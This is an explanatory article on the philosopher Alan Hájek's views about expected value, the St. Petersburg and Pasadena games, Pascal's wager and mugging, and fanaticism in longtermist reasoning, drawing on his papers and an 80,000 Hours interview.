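# Alan Hájek on Pascal's mugging, fanaticism and expected-value arguments for longtermism

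## Hájek's question, his method and the theory he tests

Alan Hájek is a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University. He works on probability, decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain) and counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened if things had gone differently). He studied mathematics and statistics in Melbourne, took a doctorate in philosophy at Princeton and taught at Caltech before moving to Canberra. He is known for arguing that most counterfactuals are false, and that the conclusion of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for betting on God's existence, does not follow from its premises.

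Much of Hájek's work on decisions bears on whether a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should outweigh a modest but certain good. Under the standard theory of rational choice, it should if the payoff is large enough. That seems sensible when someone fastens a seat belt for a short drive, but much less so when a stranger promises a fortune too large to count in return for one's wallet.

### Expected value and utility

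The standard theory ranks options by their expected value. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, explain the calculation with a bet on a fair coin. (Elizabeth Jackson is a philosopher at Saint Louis University who works on belief and religion.) If the coin lands heads, you receive $10. If it lands tails, you pay $1. For each option, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results:

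- Take the bet: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5
- Decline it: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 0) = 0

Since 4.5 is more than 0, you should take the bet. The $4.50 is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it serves as a score for the option, though nobody who takes the bet will receive that amount.

The calculation assumes that you care only about the money and that each extra dollar matters as much to you as the last. Most people are not like that, so decision theorists replace dollars with utility, a number for how much someone values an outcome. Utility need not be proportional to money, since ten more dollars may matter a good deal to a student and not at all to a millionaire. In terms of utility, you would have reason to refuse the coin bet only if losing one dollar mattered more to you than gaining ten.

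The rule is then to choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Hájek is wary of phrases like "the best option", because "the" implies there is exactly one. Two options might tie, or the options might get better and better without end, so that none is best. Hájek and Jackson therefore require an agent to maximise expected utility only where a maximum exists.

A series of small steps can lead the rule to choices far from common sense. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives advice on careers that do good, interviewed Hájek for its podcast in 2022, and the episode notes include a series of this kind. The first choice is between saving one life for sure and saving three lives with a probability of one half. The gamble saves 1.5 lives on average, and many people would take it. Each further step triples the lives and halves the probability, giving nine lives at one in four, then 27 at one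 in eight, so the expected number of lives saved rises by half each time. After twenty steps the offer is a chance of about one in a million of saving 3,486,784,401 people. Its expected value of roughly 3,325 lives is the highest in the series, but someone who takes it will almost certainly save nobody. (The notes mistakenly give the final probability as 0.00000009 per cent; twenty halvings leave about 0.000095 per cent.)

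### Credence, regularity and the size of the stakes

The probabilities in such sums need an interpretation. Some probabilities seem to belong to the world whatever anyone thinks, such as the even chance that a radium atom decays within 1,600 years. The ones that matter for a stranger's promise are credences, which are a person's degrees of confidence, measured from 0 to 1. Hájek measures a credence by comparing it with a lottery. If you think rain tomorrow is more likely than drawing one of the first 60 tickets out of 100, but less likely than drawing one of the first 70, your credence in rain is between 0.6 and 0.7. The comparison presumably gets harder as the numbers shrink, and few people could tell a credence of one in a billion from one of one in a trillion, even though the expected value can differ a thousandfold between them.

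Philosophers disagree about how far rationality fixes a person's credences. On the most permissive view, credences need only obey the axioms of probability, so a person may be nearly certain that the sun will not rise tomorrow. On the strictest view, a body of evidence allows exactly one credence in each claim. Hájek finds something wrong with both views. Many philosophers who want more than the axioms add regularity, the rule that only impossibilities should get credence 0. Hájek prefers to call credences that follow this rule "open-minded" in his paper on his former teacher, *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*.

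Regularity matters here because multiplying by zero is the only sure way to stop a huge payoff from dominating the sum. A well-known difficulty for regularity is that, on the usual mathematics, the probability that a radium atom decays at exactly noon tomorrow is 0, yet it could happen. Hájek and Jackson therefore treat regularity as a contested proposal. Hájek's arguments about strange bets don't need full regularity. Someone who gives it up because of the radium atom may still think it dogmatic to give a far-fetched offer credence 0, since the evidence against the offer, however strong, is not strong enough to justify that.

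The dispute about value is over whether utility is bounded, meaning that no outcome's utility can exceed some fixed finite amount. Utility can be unbounded even if every outcome has finite value, just as there is no largest whole number although every whole number is finite. If utility is unbounded, a large enough prize can make up for any probability above 0, however small.

Outside academic philosophy, the question comes up most often with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in what we do now. Many longtermists give priority to existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Because the future could contain a vast number of people, even a very slight reduction in such a risk can have a very large expected value. Whether to pay for that reduction may depend on how one treats small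 probabilities.

### Checking extreme cases

As a graduate student, Hájek noticed that good philosophers used the same techniques repeatedly, and he began to write them down. His list now has hundreds. He especially likes checking extreme cases. A sweeping claim covers an enormous range of cases, so it is easier to start with the extremes, such as the first or last case, or the biggest or smallest. If there is a counterexample, it is often there. For example, the claim that every event has a cause is hard to assess in general, but one can ask about the first event. If that was the Big Bang, and nothing caused it, the claim is false.

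The same move can suggest a view as well as refute one. Hájek offered longtermism, with a "maybe", as an example. People naturally attend to the near effects of what they do. Someone who extends that horizon as far as possible starts to wonder about effects until the end of history, and pulling it back a little leaves a less extreme thought that still conflicts with common sense. This describes how someone might arrive at longtermism but gives no reason to think the view true.

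Applied to expected utility, the method leads to bets with gigantic or infinite payoffs. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Hájek, objected that many things break down at extremes without being any worse in ordinary cases. Hájek replied that this is why the method is useful. We spend our lives among ordinary cases, so extreme ones do not occur to us, and a theory's problems can go unnoticed for a long time.

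He also knows that one can misuse such techniques. Every term in the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... is greater than zero, but the limit is zero, so what holds for every term may fail at the limit. This caution applies to his own subject, since a verdict about infinite payoffs may not hold for very large finite ones, or vice versa. He also thinks that one awkward case is usually not enough to refute a theory. More often, he thinks, problems accumulate and each repair makes the theory more complicated, until it no longer explains much.

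### The real orange

An obvious reply is that nobody will ever offer such a bet. Jeffrey gave the classic version in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He argued that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payoff, "is a liar", since no bank could cover the possible winnings. If the Treasury printed the money, inflation would destroy its value.

Hájek agrees that the offer would be a lie, but he argues from Jeffrey's own premises that this settles nothing. In Jeffrey's theory, what it is rational to do depends on the agent's opinions, and the facts about banks matter only through those opinions. Suppose you give the offer a credence of one in a trillion. A trillionth of an infinite expectation is still infinite. To avoid this result, you would have to be completely certain that the offer is false, and the axioms of probability don't require that.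 Jeffrey also built his theory of knowledge on the idea that opinions about the world need not rest on certainties.

Hájek works out a subtler reading of Jeffrey, on which the theory restricts probabilities and utilities jointly. If you give a game some positive probability, then its payoffs cannot, for you, grow fast enough to make the expectation infinite. This restriction follows from Jeffrey's axioms about preference, so it is not ad hoc. Hájek still finds it odd, because it would seem to make your opinions about how a coin will land depend on the prizes attached to the tosses.

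In the interview he compared Jeffrey's reply to a story about the physicist Richard Feynman and the Banach-Tarski theorem. According to the theorem, one can divide a solid ball into a finite number of pieces and rearrange them into two solid balls, each the size of the original. Someone put this to Feynman as a claim about an orange, and he bet that it was false. When he heard that the cuts had to be infinitely precise, he protested, "I thought you meant a real orange." Hájek sympathises, but he does not think our theory of volume is sound merely because no knife is sharp enough. He likewise objects to a theory of rational choice that depends on keeping one's "fingers crossed that there are no sufficiently large bank accounts". Philosophers do not usually dismiss a thought experiment just because nobody has carried it out.

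The comparison helps him less than it might seem to. After Banach and Tarski's result, mathematicians accepted that some sets of points have no volume, including some of the pieces of the divided ball, and kept the theory for everything else. A defender of expected utility could likewise say that some gambles have no expected utility. Nover and Hájek's *Vexing expectations* describes a possible example, a game in which rewards alternate with penalties and the total depends on the order in which they are added. But a person who is offered such a gamble has to accept it or turn it down, whereas a mathematician can leave an unmeasurable set alone.

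On the rival view, decision theory is a tool for the choices people actually face, and impossible bets no more discredit it than particles near the speed of light discredit Newton's mechanics. But Hájek and Jackson present the theory as applying, at least in principle, to any decision, and an impossible bet is a fair test of a claim that broad. Someone who claims less must explain where the theory stops working, and it is hard to draw that line in a way that excludes the strange cases. If you give even a minute credence to ending up in one of these games tonight, the calculation for choosing between pizza and Chinese food goes wrong too. Hájek also pointed out that many religious people believe in an infinite reward, which makes Pascal's wager a live practical problem in a way that the orange never was. The offer of three billion lives at one in a million doesn't involve infinity.

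In practice he is closer to Jeffrey than the argument suggests. Asked how anyone should use expected value in daily life, he said that "for practical purposes, I think you have to be dogmatic", and either give the wild possibilities zero credence or ignore them. He wants to quarantine the paradoxes, much as Hume left his doubts in the study and went to play backgammon, but he complains that the quarantine has no theoretical justification yet.

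### Where his views are on record

Hájek's papers are the strongest sources for his views because they passed peer review and contain his full arguments. Those on expectations include "Vexing expectations" (2004) and its sequel "Perplexing expectations" (2006), both written with Harris Nover, and "Waging War on Pascal's Wager" (2003), which he wrote alone. They are mostly about infinite or undefined expectations, so they are a better guide to his view of the St. Petersburg game than of charity or the far future.

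The chapter with Jackson comes closer to those subjects. It appears in Avnur and Ariew's *A Companion to Pascal*, which Wiley issued as an e-book in December 2025. The bookseller Akademika dates the hardback to 19 January 2026 and lists the chapter as the last of 29. The freely available version is an earlier draft that carries a request to cite the published text, so its exact wording is provisional. Claims that Hájek and Jackson assert together can fairly be attributed to both, but the chapter is a survey, and they may not hold the positions they only describe. Where they differ, they say who holds which view. Hájek worries that some repairs to the wager betray Pascal's theology, while Jackson, in work with Andrew Rogers, is more willing to give up that theology.

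The interview is the fullest record of how Hájek connects these problems with longtermism. He and Wiblin recorded it in July 2022, partly on stage at an effective altruism conference and partly in Hájek's office. 80,000 Hours released it that October and again on 25 February 2025, as *Alan Hájek on puzzles and paradoxes in probability and expected value* (2025). It is good evidence of what he finds plausible and what he will concede under questioning, but weaker evidence of his settled views. He was speaking off the cuff, Wiblin supplied many of the ideas about doing good, and Hájek said that ethics is "not my area of specialisation".

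In the interview, Hájek argued against objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best actual or would-be consequences. This part of the interview has firmer backing, because he took up the same case in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024), a talk at Simon Fraser University. The episode notes need more caution. They describe him as leaning towards sticking with expected value and accepting its odd implications, but he is more tentative in the transcript. There he defends an infinite price for the St. Petersburg game as perhaps "not so crazy after all", and adds that he has accepted that conclusion "at least in print".

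## Infinite payoffs: the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's wager

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if the first head comes on toss 1, $4 if it comes on toss 2, and in general 2^n dollars if it comes on toss n. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version, with a die, in a 1713 letter. The game is named after the St. Petersburg journal in which his cousin Daniel published a solution in 1738.

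The probability that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so the expected winnings are:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ... = ∞

If you care only about expected dollars, you should pay any finite price to play once. Yet half the time you would win just $2, and three times out of four you would win no more than $4. You would win $100 or more only if the first six tosses all landed tails, which has a probability of 1 in 64. Hájek and Jackson think most people would not pay more than $20.

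### Five kinds of reply

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hájek sorted the replies by which part of the calculation they change.

One response to the St. Petersburg game, from the philosopher Lara Buchak, is to give small chances of a gain less weight than their probabilities. If the weighting squares each probability, a 1/8 chance of winning an extra $8 counts as a 1/64 chance. The game's value is then finite, but prizes of 4^n dollars make it infinite again. Buchak acknowledges that her weighting does not solve the paradox by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, she also has to let people ignore sufficiently small probabilities.

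Daniel Bernoulli instead proposed measuring the payoffs by their utility, which grows as the logarithm of money, so that each doubling of your wealth adds the same utility. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore any money you already have, a prize of 2^n dollars has utility n, and the game's expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + ... = 2. That equals the utility of a guaranteed $4, which seems a sensible price for the game.

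Logarithmic utility no longer resolves the paradox if the prizes grow faster. Suppose the prize is 2^(2^n) dollars, which gives $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and then about $4.3 billion. The base-2 logarithm of 2^(2^n) is 2^n, so each term in the expected utility is again 1/2^n × 2^n = 1, and the sum is infinite. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that one can always restore the paradox by raising the prizes enough to make up for the declining value of money. Only a ceiling on utility would prevent this.

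A third approach is to combine probabilities and utilities differently. Under maximin, for instance, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so you would never pay more than $2 for the game. Hájek likes a less drastic theory called weighted linear utility theory. The economist Chew Soo Hong introduced it, and Chris Bottomley and Tim Williamson, both former students at Hájek's university, developed it further. Each outcome has a weight as well as a utility. To value an option, you multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and its weight, add up the results, and divide by the sum of each outcome's probability times its weight.

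Suppose, for illustration, that utility equals dollars and that each prize's weight is 1 divided by its utility. For the St. Petersburg game, the first sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. The sum you divide by is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3, so the game is worth $3. Bigger prizes cannot make this infinite, because each prize times its weight is always 1. Hájek said that the revised theories all have paradoxes of their own, and that a negative St. Petersburg game, with escalating losses, creates problems for some of them.

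One could also keep the formula but drop the requirement to maximize. Someone who satisfices settles for an option that is good enough, and might take $30 rather than play. Satisficing lets you turn down the game at a high price, but it still allows you to pay a million dollars to play, which was the absurd result.

The last reply, which few philosophers give, is to accept that the game is worth more than any finite amount. Hájek and Harris Nover published a defense of it in 2006.

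### The argument for an infinite price

If the organisers call off the game when no head has come up by toss 10, its expected value is the sum of ten 1s, which is 10. With the cut-off at toss 11, the expected value is 11, and so on. The full game always pays at least as much as any of these shorter games, and it pays more if the first head comes after the cut-off. Its expected value is therefore greater than every whole number.

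Hájek compares the full game with each shorter game in turn, and never assumes that the full game must resemble the shorter ones. This argument is therefore not undermined by his warning that the limit of a sequence may lack a property that all its terms share.

The weaker step in Hájek's argument is the value he gives the shorter games. A game that ends after 100 tosses has an expected value of $100, but the chance of winning that much is still about 1 in 64. Someone who would not pay $100 for the full game is unlikely to pay it for this one. Hájek treats it as agreed that the theory is plausible in finite cases, but a sceptic can deny this. Still, he has shown that the sceptic's objection cannot be only to infinite payoffs, because anyone who puts a finite price on the full game must also price some of the finite games below their expected value.

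The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem. You know that your winnings will be finite, and it seems irrational to knowingly pay more than you will receive, so how could it be rational to pay more than any finite amount? But any price you pay is finite, and for any finite price there is some chance of winning more, so you never know that you are overpaying.

Hájek raised a more serious objection in his tribute to Richard Jeffrey. If the game is worth infinitely much, so is a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it. You would pay a million dollars for that chance as readily as for the game itself. A seller could keep lowering the chance, and you would not object, until you were almost sure to lose your money. Hájek wrote that this indifference "certainly seems irrational, and perhaps even incoherent". This judgment is hard to reconcile with valuing the game infinitely,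 unless one can distinguish larger infinities from smaller ones. He suggests looking for a theory that does so.

### Is there a ceiling on utility?

A ceiling on how much a prize can be worth to the player would remove the problem. In a 1728 letter about the game, Gabriel Cramér wrote that a sensible man would get no more pleasure from 20 million coins than from 10 million. If no prize above 2^24 dollars (about $16.8 million) is worth more to you than that one, the first 24 terms of the sum add up to 24, the rest add up to 1, and the game is worth $25.

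The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a rational agent's utility should be bounded because otherwise the paradox arises. On its own, this looks like choosing a premise to avoid a conclusion, but the axioms of expected utility theory, especially continuity, provide independent support. If you prefer C to B and B to A, continuity requires some gamble between A and C that you consider exactly as good as B. Let A be $1, B be $2 and C be something of infinite utility. No such gamble exists, since any chance of C, however slim, makes the gamble better than $2.

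The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the axioms imply bounded utility, but Hájek and Jackson point out that the continuity axiom is consistent with unbounded utility. Continuity rules out any single thing of infinite utility, but utilities can all be finite and still have no upper bound. Deriving a bound requires also applying the axiom to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. If utility were unbounded, these would include a St. Petersburg game of infinite utility, which continuity rules out.

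Hájek also lists the economist Robert Aumann among the supporters of a bound on utility. Aumann observed that the prizes could be religious or aesthetic experiences, or the excitement of research that might lead to a great discovery, instead of money or goods. So saying that the rich get tired of money doesn't resolve the paradox, because the game could offer these experiences as prizes if they can get better without limit.

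Hájek concedes that people probably do have a saturation point, but he objects to making it a principle of rationality. Length, volume and time have no upper limit, and he asks why utility should have one. When a quantity does have a limit, we can usually say what it is and why, as with probability, which stops at 1, or angle, at 360 degrees, but nobody has done that for utility. Hájek once had a student at Caltech who hated his hometown so much that he joked that his utility was his distance from it. The idea does not seem incoherent.

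The tribute to Jeffrey contains a more technical objection to requiring bounded utility. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences fix a unique set of probabilities only if the agent's utilities are unbounded both above and below. If rationality required bounded utility, then according to the theory nobody could have precise credences, even in principle.

In his strongest argument, the prizes are happy people rather than benefits to the player. Hájek thinks each new person should count equally. Saying that the ten-millionth person matters less than the first sounds much worse than saying that your tenth million dollars matters less to you than your first. Wiblin added that if total value had a ceiling, the value of creating someone on Earth might depend on how many aliens there are.

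A defender of the bound can reply that how good an outcome is differs from how much weight it should have in a choice between gambles. Perhaps each person adds the same amount of goodness, while the weight we multiply by its probability levels off. This is consistent, but when lives are at stake, the extra caution means giving some people's lives less weight in the decision because many others are already safe. Hájek's argument shows that Cramér's point about money cannot simply carry over to ethics, though it does not prove that utility is unbounded.

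### The Pasadena game

Accepting the result is not even possible in the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, because there is no result to accept. The coin-tossing is the same, but if the first head comes on an odd-numbered toss n you win 2^n/n, and if n is even you pay 2^n/n. Multiplying by the probabilities gives this series:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ...

The terms add up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, in this order. Taking two negative terms after each positive one halves the total. Riemann proved that reordering the terms can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nover and Hájek imagine writing each payoff on a card, dropping the cards and stacking them in a new order. This does not change the game, so it should not change the game's value.

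The Altadena game adds a dollar to every payoff in the Pasadena game. It is plainly better, but expected utility theory doesn't rank the two. The mathematician Terrence Fine showed that the standard axioms allow any finite values for both games, so one could even prefer the Pasadena game. Hájek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations*, treat this as a reason to reject the standard theory and call for new axioms. Extensions of the theory have been proposed, but Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, shows that they often give no ranking either, even where the right one seems obvious.

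Bounded utility would again solve the problem, since the series always has a definite sum if the payoffs cannot grow without limit. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, recommend it as the more realistic approach. The Pasadena game therefore makes it harder to reject a ceiling on utility, as Hájek does.

### A one-in-a-trillion credence

So far we have assumed you know the game is genuine. If you are almost sure that the person offering it is lying, Hájek's reply to Jeffrey applies. Even a one-in-a-trillion credence that the game is genuine leaves its expected value infinite. Philosophers call this swamping, meaning that an infinite payoff outweighs everything else in the sum as long as its probability is above 0.

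Hájek concludes that you face a dilemma. If you give the offer any positive credence, you are practically irrational, because all your options have infinite expected utility and you have no reason to prefer one over another. If you give it a credence of 0, you are theoretically irrational, because your evidence against it is not that decisive.

Both parts of the dilemma depend on utility having no upper limit. If no outcome can be worth more than a million units of utility, a one-in-a-trillion chance is worth at most a millionth of a unit, so you can keep an open mind and still ignore the stranger. The dilemma is therefore mainly a problem for people who share Hájek's view of utility.

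### Pascal's wager

In the St. Petersburg game each prize is finite and only the sum is infinite. Pascal's wager has a single infinite prize, salvation. Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, so he asked what it would be best to do. To wager for God is to take up a way of life that fosters belief. The utilities are:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | finite |
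| Wager against God | finite | finite |

If you give God's existence any positive probability, wagering for God has infinite expected utility and wagering against has finite expected utility. Pascal concludes that rationality requires you to wager for God.

Most critics had attacked the premises and granted that the conclusion follows from them. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants the premises and argues that it does not follow. He builds on earlier work by Jeffrey and Antony Duff. Suppose you toss a coin, and wager for God if it lands heads and against God if it lands tails. The expected utility is:

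(1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × something finite) = ∞

This equals the expected utility of wagering for God outright, so maximising expected utility gives no reason to prefer either. The same is true if you wager for God only if your lottery ticket wins. Even if the chance of winning is one in a million, infinity multiplied by that chance is still infinity. Philosophers call such plans mixed strategies.

The same reasoning gives every other action infinite expected utility. If you ignore Pascal and go for a beer, there is still a positive probability that you will end up wagering for God, and this is true even of a devil worshipper. Comparing expected utilities therefore gives no reason to prefer one action to another. Pascal relied on swamping so that the exact probability of God's existence would not matter, but swamping also makes the exact probability that you will wager irrelevant.

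George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing the act with the highest probability of salvation. Hájek finds this plausible, but notes that it is an extra premise, so Pascal's own argument remains invalid. In the interview he also wondered how the rule would work in general. If every act has some chance of an infinite payoff, every choice is a tie, so you would always use the tie-breaker and never compare ordinary expected values. He would like to see the rule derived from more basic axioms, and mentioned Paul Bartha's relative utility theory, which compares ratios of utilities, as an attempt to do this.

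Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, objects that you can toss the coin more than once. If it lands tails and you remain an atheist, you face the same decision as before. If it was rational to toss the coin then, it is rational to toss it again. Sooner or later it will land heads, so you may as well believe now. Hájek had written that after a losing toss you still have infinite expected utility whatever you do next. Monton compares this to claiming that a lottery ticket keeps its value after it has lost.

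The comparison works only if you had no way to win the prize without the ticket. If you might still come to believe in some other way, your expected utility remains infinite without another toss. Monton accepts that his argument does not apply to people who might end up believing without trying, and that must include almost everyone. He also points out that you could plan to start believing in 50 years. If you might live that long, this plan also has infinite expected utility.

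Hájek offers four valid versions of the wager. One uses surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole, so deciding by coin toss whether to wager is worse than wagering outright. Another replaces infinity with a finite number large enough that even the most sceptical person who gives God's existence a positive, non-infinitesimal probability should wager. Hájek objects that neither version fits Pascal's theology, because Pascal thought nothing could be better than salvation, and one can always add to a finite or surreal number. This objection matters to a reader of Pascal, but much less to someone who only wants to know whether a huge reward can outweigh a tiny probability, since the finite version works well enough for that purpose.

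### Being dogmatic in practice

Hájek advises being dogmatic in everyday life so that cases like the St. Petersburg game stay out of expected-value calculations. He learned one way to do this from a statistician, who leaves such cases out of the model from the start. If you never consider the St. Petersburg game when choosing a restaurant, you never have to assign it a credence.

This is sound advice for choosing dinner, but giving the game probability 0 means accepting the theoretical irrationality in his own dilemma, and leaving the game out of the model has the same effect on the expected utility. He accepts an infinite price in theory but advises people to set their credences so that it never affects what they do. The expected utility calculation then gives sensible answers only after someone has decided which possibilities to include, and the theory has no rule for deciding that. Hájek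 has criticised one proposed rule, which lets people ignore sufficiently small probabilities.

Some people also can't follow the advice. A Christian who thinks salvation is quite likely cannot exclude it as a wild possibility, and Wiblin suggested that a physicist might give a one-in-a-thousand chance to a universe in which people could live forever. The advice is also about infinite payoffs, so it gives no guidance on an improbable prize that is finite but extremely large.

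## Finite payoffs: Pascal's mugging and the dispute over fanaticism

The best-known case of an improbable but finite prize is Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, introduced it on the forum LessWrong in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2009. As Hájek and Jackson retell Bostrom's story, a mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley and demands his wallet. In return he promises to use magic to give Pascal another 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days of life. Pascal hardly believes him, but he does not think the promise deserves a credence of 0, so he settles on one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The expected value of handing it over is:

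10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days

So Pascal gives up his wallet. Hájek's objection to the wager doesn't help him here, because with a finite prize, tossing a coin to decide is no longer as good as simply handing the wallet over. The coin toss would give him an expected payoff of only about 50 days.

Hájek and Jackson extend the story to strangers who have never spoken to you. Someone in a stadium crowd might also have the mugger's powers, and might also reward you for your wallet. If the possible reward is large enough, you should hand your wallet to this person, and then do the same with the next person. But a stranger might also repay the gift with a vast number of days of misery. Once you include those possibilities, it is hard to tell what the sum will be.

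Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan use this kind of symmetry to defend Pascal. For every mugger who would reward you for paying, there might be an opposite mugger who would reward you for refusing. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, and you can keep your wallet and still maximise expected utility. But your credences in the two have to be within 1 per cent of each other, because with 10^18 days at stake, a difference of more than 10^−18 outweighs the wallet. That is plausible for silent strangers in a crowd, but the man in the alley has made the offer, which is some evidence, however weak, that he rewards people who pay.

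Pascal could also lower his credence as the promise grows. A bigger promise is more likely to be a lie, and if his credence falls as fast as the promise rises, the expected value never gets large. Hájek found it odd to link probabilities to prizes when the probabilities came from a coin, but the link is natural when they depend on a stranger's word. This reply may justify Pascal in keeping his wallet, but it does not apply when the probability stays fixed, as in a lottery, and only the prize grows.

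### What fanaticism claims

Fanaticism is the view that for any finite good and any non-zero probability, there is some finite good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the first good for certain. Hájek and Jackson's example compares a donation that is certain to save 1,000 people from malaria with a one in 10,000 chance of something better, perhaps saving a billion lives through speculative research on unlikely catastrophes. The gamble saves 100,000 lives on average, but 9,999 times out of 10,000 it saves nobody. Fanaticism implies that some finite number of lives would make the gamble better, but not that a billion is enough.

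Anyone who maximises expected utility, and thinks utility has no upper limit, has to accept this. Call the certain good x and the probability p, and let getting nothing have utility 0. Since utility is unbounded, there is a finite good y with utility greater than u(x)/p, and therefore:

p × u(y) > u(x)

This is an inference from Hájek's premises, not something he states. He argues against a ceiling on utility and is inclined, with hesitation, to accept what expected utility theory implies about the St. Petersburg game. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) lists him with Pascal and Derek Parfit among the few defenders of fanaticism or similar verdicts. Wilkinson adds that even they mostly accept such verdicts because expected value theory requires it, without offering independent reasons.

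Changing the decision theory does not always prevent fanaticism. If you square each probability, as in the earlier illustration of Buchak's approach, one in 10,000 becomes one in 100 million, but a large enough prize makes up for that. The weighted linear utility theory that Hájek likes can avoid fanaticism. With the weights used earlier for the St. Petersburg game, a one in 10,000 chance of any prize, with $1 otherwise, is never worth more than about $1.0001. But with the same weights, a coin toss between $1 and any prize is worth less than $2, which is far too cautious.

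### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to treat probabilities below some threshold as 0. The philosopher Nicholas Smith proposed a version of this in 2014 to deal with the Pasadena game. Smith holds that, for any lottery, a fully rational agent need not consider outcomes less likely than some threshold above 0. The threshold can vary from one lottery to another, which limits the principle's use against the mugger. According to Wilkinson, Smith's preferred reading sets the threshold for any lottery with finitely many outcomes below the probability of the least likely one, so the principle would not let Pascal ignore any outcome. Ruling out fanaticism requires a single threshold for every lottery, like the one the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed.

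Smith argues that decision-making is a practical activity. People cannot work out probabilities with perfect precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes of probability 0 must allow a small margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need its own margin, which would double the threshold, and that repeating this step would eventually let people ignore everything.

Hájek also criticised Smith's proposal in *Unexpected Expectations* (2014), where he discusses whether practical norms must be tolerant in this way and how far decision theory should idealise. Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that Smith must either give up dominance reasoning, which favours the option that turns out better in every case, or let people run arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Discounting could permit such risks because one can divide a large risk into many possibilities that are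 each unlikely enough to ignore.

The same difficulty affects good outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and someone who ignored them all would see no value in the offer. Pietro Cibinel's 2023 objection also concerns lotteries in which every outcome is improbable. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the unlikely extremes, the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties. Strangely, this would make creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

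Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to money pumps, series of trades that leave them worse off whatever happens. Suppose you ignore probabilities below one in 1,000. You hold a voucher with a one in ten chance of turning into a lottery ticket, which has a one in 500 chance of paying $10,000. Your overall chance of winning is one in 5,000, so you ignore it and pay a cent to swap the voucher for one with the same one in ten chance of turning into $1. If it does, you pay another cent to exchange the dollar for the lottery ticket, because one in 500 is above your threshold. You then have the ticket you would have had anyway, but you are two cents poorer. If the voucher fails, you have lost one cent. Each swap looks good when it is offered, though you could avoid the loss by foreseeing the second and refusing the first.

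No threshold seems to match people's judgments either. Hájek and Jackson borrow a case from Patrick Kaczmarek in which a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of people. In exchange for your wallet, he will release it if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Handing over the wallet seems more reasonable here than in the alley, even though snow is extremely unlikely. Some philosophers would therefore ignore only far-fetched possibilities, but it is hard to say which possibilities are far-fetched.

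Hájek's criticism of Smith is in tension with his own advice to be dogmatic about wild possibilities in practice. Smith's argument also starts from the limits of real people. The two positions are compatible if Hájek means that ignoring such possibilities is a useful habit but not fully rational, whereas Smith thinks a fully rational person may ignore them. That reading fits Hájek's complaint that his quarantine has no theoretical justification yet.

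Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a possible justification. Evidence is often too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, and in such cases there is sometimes good reason to round down to 0. Hájek made a related point in 2000, when he argued that the wager fails if a person may have an imprecise credence in God's existence, over a range that includes 0. One could say the same of the mugger, but Hájek objects to credences of 0, so a range that includes 0 would need some other defence.

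### Fifty thousand trades

The case for fanaticism does not depend on expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas begin with a person on their deathbed, to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, for 100 years with probability 0.999^2. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, with this probability:

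0.999^50,000 ≈ 2 in 10^22

The person dies that night, as anyone could have predicted.

If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the last ticket is better than the first. (Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.) Beckstead and Thomas generalise this into a choice between three unattractive positions:

- Recklessness: nearly the same view as fanaticism.
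- Timidity: however strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there are cases where no increase in the payoff can make up for one.
- Intransitivity: "better than" is not transitive after all.

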